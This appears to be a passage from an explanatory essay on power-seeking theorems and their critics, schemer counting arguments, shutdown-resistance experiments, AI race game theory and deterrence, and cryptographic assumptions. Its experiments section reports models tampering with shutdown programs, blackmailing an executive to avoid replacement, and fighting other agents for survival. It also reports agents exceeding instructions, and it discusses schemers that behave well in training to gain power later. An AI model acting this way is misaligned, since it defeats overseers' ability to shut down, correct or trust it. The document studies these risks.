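The general proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with another outcome's gives a reward function that makes the other outcome better than shutdown. Each reward function that makes shutdown best can therefore be matched with at least one that doesn't, and in this example with ten.

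Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future and could settle permanently somewhere other than shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, escaping the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, although few resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that they have not proved a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that some of the permuted reward functions may be more likely than others, since designers try to specify good ones.

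That last caution concerns the main bridge assumption, which is that an AI system is equally likely to end up with any of the permuted goals. The figure of ten in eleven is a probability only if that assumption holds.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this work supports the wrong conclusion. Predictions of catastrophe require agents that want power strongly enough to permanently disempower humanity, and avoiding shutdown is a much weaker aim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Also, an agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its own goals, which could include saving the whales. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that agents would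 disempower humanity. That would require separate arguments that people would stand in the agent's way and that nothing else it values would restrain it.

Thorstad then shows that the count is easily reversed by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the ten other outcomes remain, the best outcome lies in Dreamland for 100 out of every 110 orderings, or about 91 per cent, so most goals now favour entering Dreamland.

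Defenders could accept this result, but then offering agents a Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard 100 ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that defenders who make it abandon counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

Turner explored a possible answer to Thorstad's criticism in 2022, before Thorstad published it. Real reward functions almost always depend on features of a situation, such as how many dots Pac-Man has eaten, rather than giving each state an unrelated number. If goals can depend only on features, 100 states with the same features count as one, and Dreamland loses its majority. But the choice of features then determines the result. In one of Turner's small examples, counting features instead of states raises the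 guaranteed share of goals that favour the more open path from a half to two thirds, and in another it removes the guarantee. The guarantee also disappears if goals can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, because every goal that favours survival then has a counterpart that favours death. The theorem can't determine which description of outcomes matches the goals that training produces.

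Thorstad's objection to the permutations themselves is the most damaging. An agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if they were permuted. Suppose a man assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, yet makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime. An AI system's values come from training, and the number of permutations is a poor guide to what training produces. Thorstad also expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. That forecast needs its own evidence, but his objection to the permutations doesn't depend on it.

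Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) also describes a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we assume very little about an AI system's designers, the only convergent aims are keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people may not even keep options open, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. This argument seems unconvincing if those people are about to switch the agent off. His broader result fits Turner and colleagues' theorem well, though, since they proved their results for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only conjectured the rest.

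### Technical limits and Turner's second thoughts

A forum commenter argued that the theorems apply less widely than readers would think. He said they generally don't cover environments with chance or states where the agent can undo an action, and may also fail if the agent can travel in loops. He complained that readers had to master about 20 definitions to discover this. Turner and colleagues do state their theorems for environments with chance, but they concede that irregular randomness can break the symmetry the proofs rely on. Reversible actions matter less for the shutdown result, because the agent can't reverse a shutdown.

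The same commenter thought nobody should cite the paper as formal proof of a core alignment argument. Turner replied that the paper had never claimed to be such a proof.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to studying optimal policies at all. He pointed out that nobody knows the optimal policy for the computer game StarCraft, but people can still make useful claims about the AI that plays it. Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him was a serious error that had made Turner's work much less useful.

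Turner now believes he misdirected thousands of hours into the theorems because he thought of reward as a trained system's goal. Reward mostly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and the system may end up with a different goal. He has called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he wrote two papers of them, and he worries that activists are basing proposed laws on unsound reasoning. He still thinks the results are informative about systems that do choose actions by their outcomes, and still worries that people will deliberately build such systems and give them large projects.

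### Extensions to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal. It proves a similar tendency for any retargetable decision procedure, which roughly means one whose choices can be redirected by reassigning values among the outcomes. One example is an agent that thinks of a few plans at random and picks the best. The result covers many agents that are far from optimal, but the proof still counts every permutation of those values equally.

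Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They assume that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from all those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. One of their examples is an agent trained on the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

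Suppose an agent enters a new situation where it can shut down but can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the new states played no part in its training, so every way of shuffling them is compatible with what it learned. The swapping argument works as before. If there are *n* new states the agent could keep revisiting, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is again 10/11 for *n* = 10. The proof also requires that the agent care about the distant future almost as much as the present, and that no reward be negative, because stopping early might be best if staying active brought constant penalties.

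This result answers the complaint that the original theorem ignores training, but only by assuming that training doesn't affect how the agent values anything new. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on a similar assumption, and neural networks do well because that assumption is false for them. It was also false for the CoinRun agent, which failed in a simple, understandable way rather than adopting an arbitrary goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that the result replaces the idealisation of optimal behaviour with another idealisation.

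### What survives without the count

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest thesis. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, and assumes we know nothing about their goals except that they don't value all outcomes equally. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, as they might for an agent with more money or computing power, it is almost certain to choose that situation and would give something up or take some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this definition, because a living agent has choices that a dead one lacks and can usually get much the same result as dying by doing nothing.

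Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, and Tarsney admits that his first proofs are elementary. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

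Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one, so the theorem often predicts nothing. It is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. Whether an AI system will ever have that chance depends on how the world develops. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and says he is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves.

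A much simpler argument for expecting resistance to shutdown is that, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot that wants to deliver coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off first. This argument needs no theorem or count of possible goals, but it assumes that the system pursues a future result, understands how shutdown would interfere, and doesn't care more about obeying its operators. Thornley's proposed agents, which have no preference about when they shut down, would lack this reason to resist. The argument gives no probability of resistance, but researchers can investigate whether a particular system meets its assumptions.

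### Do schemers outnumber honest models?

In 2023 the researcher Joe Carlsmith examined a related argument about *schemers*, models that behave well in training because they plan to gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal, whether making paperclips or scientific discoveries, could give a model a reason to scheme, since scoring well helps it survive until it can act freely. An honest model that scores equally well needs a more specific goal. Possible schemers therefore outnumber possible honest models among those that would do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

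Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would have shown that neural networks can't learn. They cited an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and the number of functions that fit the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Hardly any of these functions get even half of the other sums right, yet the network learned to add. Counting functions is therefore an extremely poor guide to what training will produce.

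Carlsmith answered that counting is still reasonable for someone who knows little about what training favours. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese food seems a good guess. It still seems a good guess even if we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith admits that his argument isn't rigorous, and says that evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh it.

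The restaurant analogy works because there is a natural way to count restaurants, and most people can assume that a city has many Chinese restaurants because many customers want them. There is no natural way to count possible goals. Wanting paperclips could count as one goal or as a million, one for each size and colour, just as Dreamland could count as one state or 100. The number of possible goals of some kind also doesn't reflect how likely training is to produce them.

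Some defenders of the argument reply that we should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions. That count would be more relevant because there is some evidence that training tends to find functions that many different settings produce. But Turner objects that nobody understands the settings well enough to work out what share of them would produce a schemer.

Carlsmith also gives arguments that depend on the course of training. For example, a model might pick up a long-term goal by accident and later realise that good scores would protect that goal. This requires only that training create such a goal and fail to remove it before the model understands its situation, not that schemers be numerous. Belrose and Pope's example doesn't count against this possibility, because a schemer could have generalised successfully, applying the same goal in training and afterwards.

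### Tests of shutdown resistance

To test the counting argument directly, researchers could train many agents with varied goals and check whether a larger share of them avoid shutdown as the number of other outcomes grows. If every preference ordering over the outcomes were equally likely, the share avoiding shutdown should rise from 1/2 with one alternative to 10/11 with ten. The best-known experiments instead observe existing language models in a few situations, so they can provide evidence about whether AI systems will resist shutdown but don't test the theorem.

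In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could accept this or tamper with the shutdown program. In early tests with an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini tampered in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. A larger study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Tampering rates differed greatly between models and reached 97 per cent in one case, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

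Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which one mattered more. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, neither model resisted. This fits Russell's coffee argument better than a general drive to survive, since the models apparently resisted shutdown to finish a task. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a large effect, because an extra sentence in the instructions doesn't change how many outcomes avoid shutdown.

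Also in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

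These results weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and took its refusal as a sign that language models understand which means are unacceptable. But some models in the blackmail experiment wrote that blackmail was wrong and did it anyway, so understanding a moral rule is evidently not enough to make a model follow it.

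Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested resource-seeking in 2025 in a simulated world where agents needed energy to stay alive but were not told to survive. When energy was very scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents for it at rates of over 80 per cent. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent. The models may have been imitating the many human stories about survival in their training data, rather than working out that energy and survival would serve some further goal. Results were less clear in Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, where a high score could lead to shutdown. As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still calls it an open question whether the most advanced models internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

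## Game theory and forecasts about AI races and deterrence

Developers who know how to make an AI system safer may still not take the time if they fear that a rival will overtake them. People who forecast what AI companies and governments will do often borrow from game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others choose.

### How one payoff changes the forecast

Suppose two AI labs each decide whether to develop their next system carefully or cut corners. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to Lab A and the second is its value to Lab B.

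| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by cutting corners. B is in the same position, so both cut corners and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. The forecast that cutting corners is inevitable follows only if real labs have payoffs in this order, choose once and can't bind themselves to an agreement.

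Now suppose that cutting corners against a careful rival is worth only 2, perhaps because customers would desert a lab that had an accident.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual corner-cutting is still an equilibrium, and which one the labs reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and cutting corners is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is the better choice if *p* is more than a half.

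In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as a prisoner's dilemma. They reject its payoffs, arguing that racing adds to the racer's own risks and makes opponents more likely to race. They advise readers to look only at the order of the numbers in their tables. The order is enough to find the equilibria, but not to work out how much trust cooperation needs. If being careful while the other side cuts corners were worth −8 instead of 0, the order in the stag hunt would stay the same, but A would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that B would be careful before choosing to be careful too.

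Repeating the game can also make cooperation stable, even with the same payoffs. If the labs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each would respond to a single betrayal by cutting corners from then on, mutual care is stable as long as there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. That condition fails if one lab expects to win so completely that there won't be another round.

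### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres its model on that last possibility. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1, and as good as winning if *e* is 0.

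Suppose everyone's capability is public, the enmity *e* is 1 and the leading team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success. It prefers that to losing. The leader can make overtaking pointless only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

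Surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if every team knows both. A team that cuts safety without knowing any capabilities accepts extra danger in every case where it wins, in exchange for a small chance of tipping a close race. Better-informed teams can limit their safety cuts to cases where they are weak or the race is close.

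More information doesn't always make the race more dangerous, however. With *e* and µ both at 0.5, the three risks are 50, 78 and 67 per cent, so teams that know only their own capability would make the race safer by sharing what they know. Extra teams usually increase the risk. Among ignorant teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, it rises from zero with two teams to 60 per cent with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those could plausibly finish first, so anyone applying the model has to decide which ones to count as teams.

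That is one of several bridge assumptions. The others include:

- The race has a single finishing line, and whoever crosses it first wins everything.
- Safety work only slows a team down and never makes its product more useful.
- Teams know how much risk they are taking, and they choose once, so no minor accident along the way can change their minds.
- A disaster is equally bad for everyone.
- Teams settle into the equilibrium, and no agreement, customer, court or government changes the payoffs.

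Armstrong and colleagues call the model simplified and suggest refinements, such as uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time. They also recommend building trust and merging projects, which means they don't treat disaster as inevitable.

Other modellers have made different assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and the risk falls on the developer who ignores safety rather than on everyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where unsafe choices brought faster progress but a growing personal risk. Their choices depended on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, the fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. This supports the psychological assumptions behind race models, but unlike AI developers, the participants had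 no board of directors, regulators or worried employees to answer to.

The finding about information also depends on which dangers a model includes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of their rivals' abilities and miscalculate, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Armstrong's model can't settle this disagreement because it includes accidents but not wars.

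### Deterrence by sabotage

A race to build a decisive technology might also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could prevent one. They expect that if one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

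*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *V* the value of victory and *D* the damage from retaliation. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, striking first is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than *D*(1 − π)/π. If π is a half, *V* must be greater than *D*, and if π is one in ten, *V* must be greater than nine times *D*. Well-protected weapons make both sides safer because they lower π, which raises the value victory must have to justify a first strike.

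The paper argues that this logic fails in an AGI race. A country that waits would be dominated if a rival succeeded and ruined too if the rival failed, so fear of disaster gives it less reason to hold back. The paper assumes that the first country to build AGI will dominate all others. James Fearon doubts this in the RAND collection. He points out that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance and that a nuclear power could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons.

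In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: that the ability to retaliate survives an attack, that retaliation succeeds and that nobody loses control of the weapons. A missile launch is a single event, but a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war.

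Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the parallel with MAD was "pedagogical". MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation, so an attacker doesn't need to be identifiable or able to strike second. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also name a red line, large numbers of AI systems doing AI research without people, and argue that vague threats can deter. For example, no rival has taken down the US power grid, although nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response.

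This answers several of the seven objections, but if MAIM works differently from MAD, decades without nuclear war are no evidence that it will succeed. Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it. He and two RAND colleagues had also objected that giving up an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged. If so, a country loses nothing by racing and hoping to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a country determined to race, because it would have to spend heavily on protection.

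Preemption also requires better intelligence than retaliation, because a state must act before anything has happened. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it had trained with far less hardware than they expected. Counting chips and data centres would miss an advance of that kind. It could also raise false alarms if a country bought chips for an ordinary cloud service.

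Analysts have drawn opposite advice from the Cold War analogy. Supporters of MAIM want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a serious escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the nuclear rivalry but, like Mazarr, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

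Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* more usefully splits the forecast into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The numbers are only his judgement, but a critic can see which one to dispute.

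### Auctions and Bitcoin miners

Game theory has a long record in computing and telecommunications, where its forecasts have done well in some places and badly in others.

Game theory's best-known success is in auctions. In 1961 William Vickrey showed that if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding anything except what the item is worth to them. Bidding more can change the result only by making them overpay, and bidding less only by losing them an item they could have bought for less than it was worth to them. When the US government began to auction radio spectrum in 1994, economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson designed the rules. The government sold many licences at once over repeated rounds, and bidders who stopped bidding could not return later. Search engines used similar theory to sell advertising. Early auctions charged advertisers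 whatever they had bid, so advertisers constantly adjusted their bids in response to one another. From 2002 Google charged them just enough to beat the next bidder, which removed much of the reason for these adjustments.

Auction theory alone was not enough to design spectrum auctions that worked well. In 1990, New Zealand used Vickrey's rule, under which the winner pays the second-highest bid, but set no minimum price, and one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. In an American auction in the 1990s, bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone, and the government then restricted the amounts people could bid. It could correct for what the theory had missed because it set the auction's rules, just as researchers set the rules when they have AI systems debate each other.

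Bitcoin is a harder test. Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared chain, and each block earns them new coins. A miner with 30 per cent of the computing power should earn about 30 per cent of the blocks. In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) described how a "selfish" miner could earn more by keeping a new block secret and starting on the next one. When the other miners have almost caught up, the selfish miner publishes its longer chain, and the network discards their work. The attack is profitable with more than a third of the computing power, even if no other miner builds on the attacker's block in a tie. With 40 per cent, the attacker earns about 48 per cent of the blocks. If the attacker wins every tie, any share of the computing power is enough. Eyal and Sirer proposed a rule change that would raise this minimum to a quarter.

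Yet few large selfish-mining attacks have been discovered. In 2014 one group of miners, GHash.io, briefly held about half of Bitcoin's computing power. After a public outcry it promised to stay below 40 per cent, which was still enough to profit from selfish mining, according to the theory. The model leaves out the fact that miners own coins and specialised machines that would lose value if people lost confidence in Bitcoin, and that members can leave a group that misbehaves.

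In August 2025 a blockchain project called Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of a smaller currency, Monero, which it presented as selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, traced Qubic's blocks and found that it averaged 23.4 per cent of the network's output, passing half only for a few short intervals. In the ten periods when it seemed to be withholding blocks, it had an average of 28.3 per cent of the computing power. Other miners rarely built on Qubic's block when two blocks tied, so the standard formula predicted that it would get 24.6 per cent of the accepted blocks. It got 25.8 per cent, still less than the 28.3 per cent expected from honest mining. Fewer accepted blocks made mining temporarily easier afterwards, but over the whole sequence Qubic still earned 4 per cent less than an honest miner would have.

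The theory was therefore roughly right about the payoffs. The forecast that miners would attack if and only if it was profitable was much less accurate. GHash.io gave up power it could have exploited, while Qubic attacked at a loss, perhaps for publicity. If so, the publicity didn't help the price of Qubic's own token, which fell 43 per cent during the campaign, compared with 1 per cent for Monero's.

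AI races are more like Bitcoin than a spectrum auction, because nobody sets all the rules and the players care about things missing from the model. Game-theoretic models may be more useful for choosing which payoff to change, for instance through inspections or legal liability, than for predicting what happens if nobody changes anything.

### OpenAI's pauses

In summer 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed down, though no law or treaty required it to. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause a run if they can't establish within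 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

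A one-round prisoner's dilemma predicts that no lab will pause while its rivals carry on. Anthropic did carry on, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI's decisions to pause therefore count clearly against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

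Defenders of race models can answer that, in Armstrong's model, a team with a comfortable lead, or little enmity towards its rivals, can be careful. President Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI because, he said, the United States was "leading China by a lot". But a lead over China doesn't explain why OpenAI would risk falling behind Anthropic. Low enmity might, since the heads of both companies have called for a slowdown and the leading labs signed a joint letter about pacing development. Defenders can also point out that the model predicts too little safety rather than none, which fits a first pause of only two weeks and Axios's observation that "neither is stopping".

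They could add that the incidents changed the payoffs, because a company whose models break into other firms' computers faces lawsuits and lost customers. That is plausible, but it contradicts the assumption that safety work only slows a team down, and it makes the situation look more like a stag hunt.

All these answers came after the event. Nobody had measured OpenAI's lead or its enmity towards Anthropic beforehand, and the formula fits a pause or no pause equally well if the values are chosen to suit. The pauses are also weak evidence of what a lab would do if it believed it was weeks away from a decisive advantage, which is the situation the model describes. A defender could instead choose a measure of the gap between the leading labs in advance and predict that pauses will become shorter and rarer as the gap narrows.

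## Unproved assumptions in cryptography and pure mathematics

Race models are hard to evaluate because nobody measures the payoffs beforehand. Cryptographers and number theorists also rely on claims they can't prove, but they state these claims openly and keep testing them, so we can use their record to judge how reliable informal extensions of mathematics are.

### Why cryptographers trust factoring

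NP-hardness alone doesn't make a cipher secure, because it concerns a problem's worst cases and an attacker faces typical ones. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher built on an NP-complete problem, finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The recipient had to be able to decode messages, so Merkle and Hellman began with an easy list, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. They disguised it by multiplying every number by a secret factor and keeping the remainder after dividing by another secret number. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise, which showed that the lists this cipher produced were not hard, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

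The RSA cipher, invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large random primes. Most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-hard. They trust that it is difficult because people have attacked it for decades and published their results. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated in 1977 that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after eight months, using a better method and about 1,600 computers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number with about 2,700 years of processor time. Rivest's estimate was badly wrong, but later progress has been steady enough for engineers to choose much longer numbers, typically 617 digits long.

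This record is about attackers with ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. His method reduces factoring to finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the remainders repeat. The cycle has length four, and raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a huge number the cycle is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking a 617-digit key would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million.

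Governments have begun to replace RSA with ciphers that rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that random instances of one lattice problem are at least as hard as the worst instances of another. Cryptographers usually have to assume this kind of link between the worst case and the typical one. The security of lattice ciphers still depends on the unproved assumption that the worst instances are hard, and theorems like Ajtai's are too loose to guarantee security at the sizes engineers use.

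The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, predicts that AI will discover algorithms that break ciphers now in use. If AI can find methods that people missed, then decades of failed human attempts to break a cipher are weaker evidence that it is secure.

### Random oracles

Cryptographers deliberately use a heuristic to extend many security proofs to cases the proofs don't cover. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. Proving anything about a real hash function is difficult, so in 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed a two-step method. The designer first proves the scheme secure on the assumption that everyone can consult a *random oracle*, an ideal function that returns a fresh random output for each new input and the same output whenever an input is repeated. The designer then replaces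 the oracle with a real hash function and expects the scheme to remain secure.

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved that the second step can fail. In a simplified version of their proof, they add a rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a program and checks whether it correctly predicts the hash of a certain input. If it does, the signer reveals the secret key. The scheme is secure in the ideal world because no program written in advance can predict a random oracle, except by an extremely lucky guess. In the real world, an attacker can get the key by submitting the code of the hash function as the message. This works for any hash function the designer chooses.

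Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result implied and wrote three separate conclusions. Most cryptographers kept using the random oracle method, because no sensible engineer would include the rule that the counterexample depended on. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that there was still no evidence that relying on a random oracle led to weaknesses in practice. They also gave examples of schemes whose designers had introduced new weaknesses by avoiding random oracles.

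In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a much more realistic failure, in a type of proof system that some blockchain projects use. A company that has run a long computation can use such a system to convince others that the output is right without making them repeat the work. In the original version, a checker asks random questions that the company can't foresee. To avoid this back-and-forth, designers have the company generate the questions itself by hashing what it has already written. This is secure if the hash function is a random oracle. But Khovratovich and colleagues built a computation that calculates the hash function as one of its steps, so it can anticipate the questions. They could then produce an accepted proof of a false output. They also showed how to rewrite any program, without changing what it does, so that they could "prove" whatever output they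 liked.

The attack requires a program that can compute the hash function, so designers can block it by choosing a hash function that the programs they allow are too simple to compute. The random oracle method still has a good record over three decades and many schemes. In each of its known failures, the attacker gets the scheme to process the hash function's own code. Cryptographers could have treated the 1998 counterexample as a warning about that situation instead of dismissing it as artificial.

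### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers made the opposite mistake with *obfuscation*, which means scrambling a program so that people can run it but can't learn how it works. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program under a strong definition, which requires that the scrambled code reveal nothing beyond what people could learn by running it.

The proof combines two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply. The first returns the reply if given the password and nothing otherwise. The second takes a program as input and reports whether that program returns the reply when given the password. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to guess the password to learn anything. But anyone with the code, however well scrambled, can feed the first program to the second and get the output "yes", which reveals that the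 first program contains the reply.

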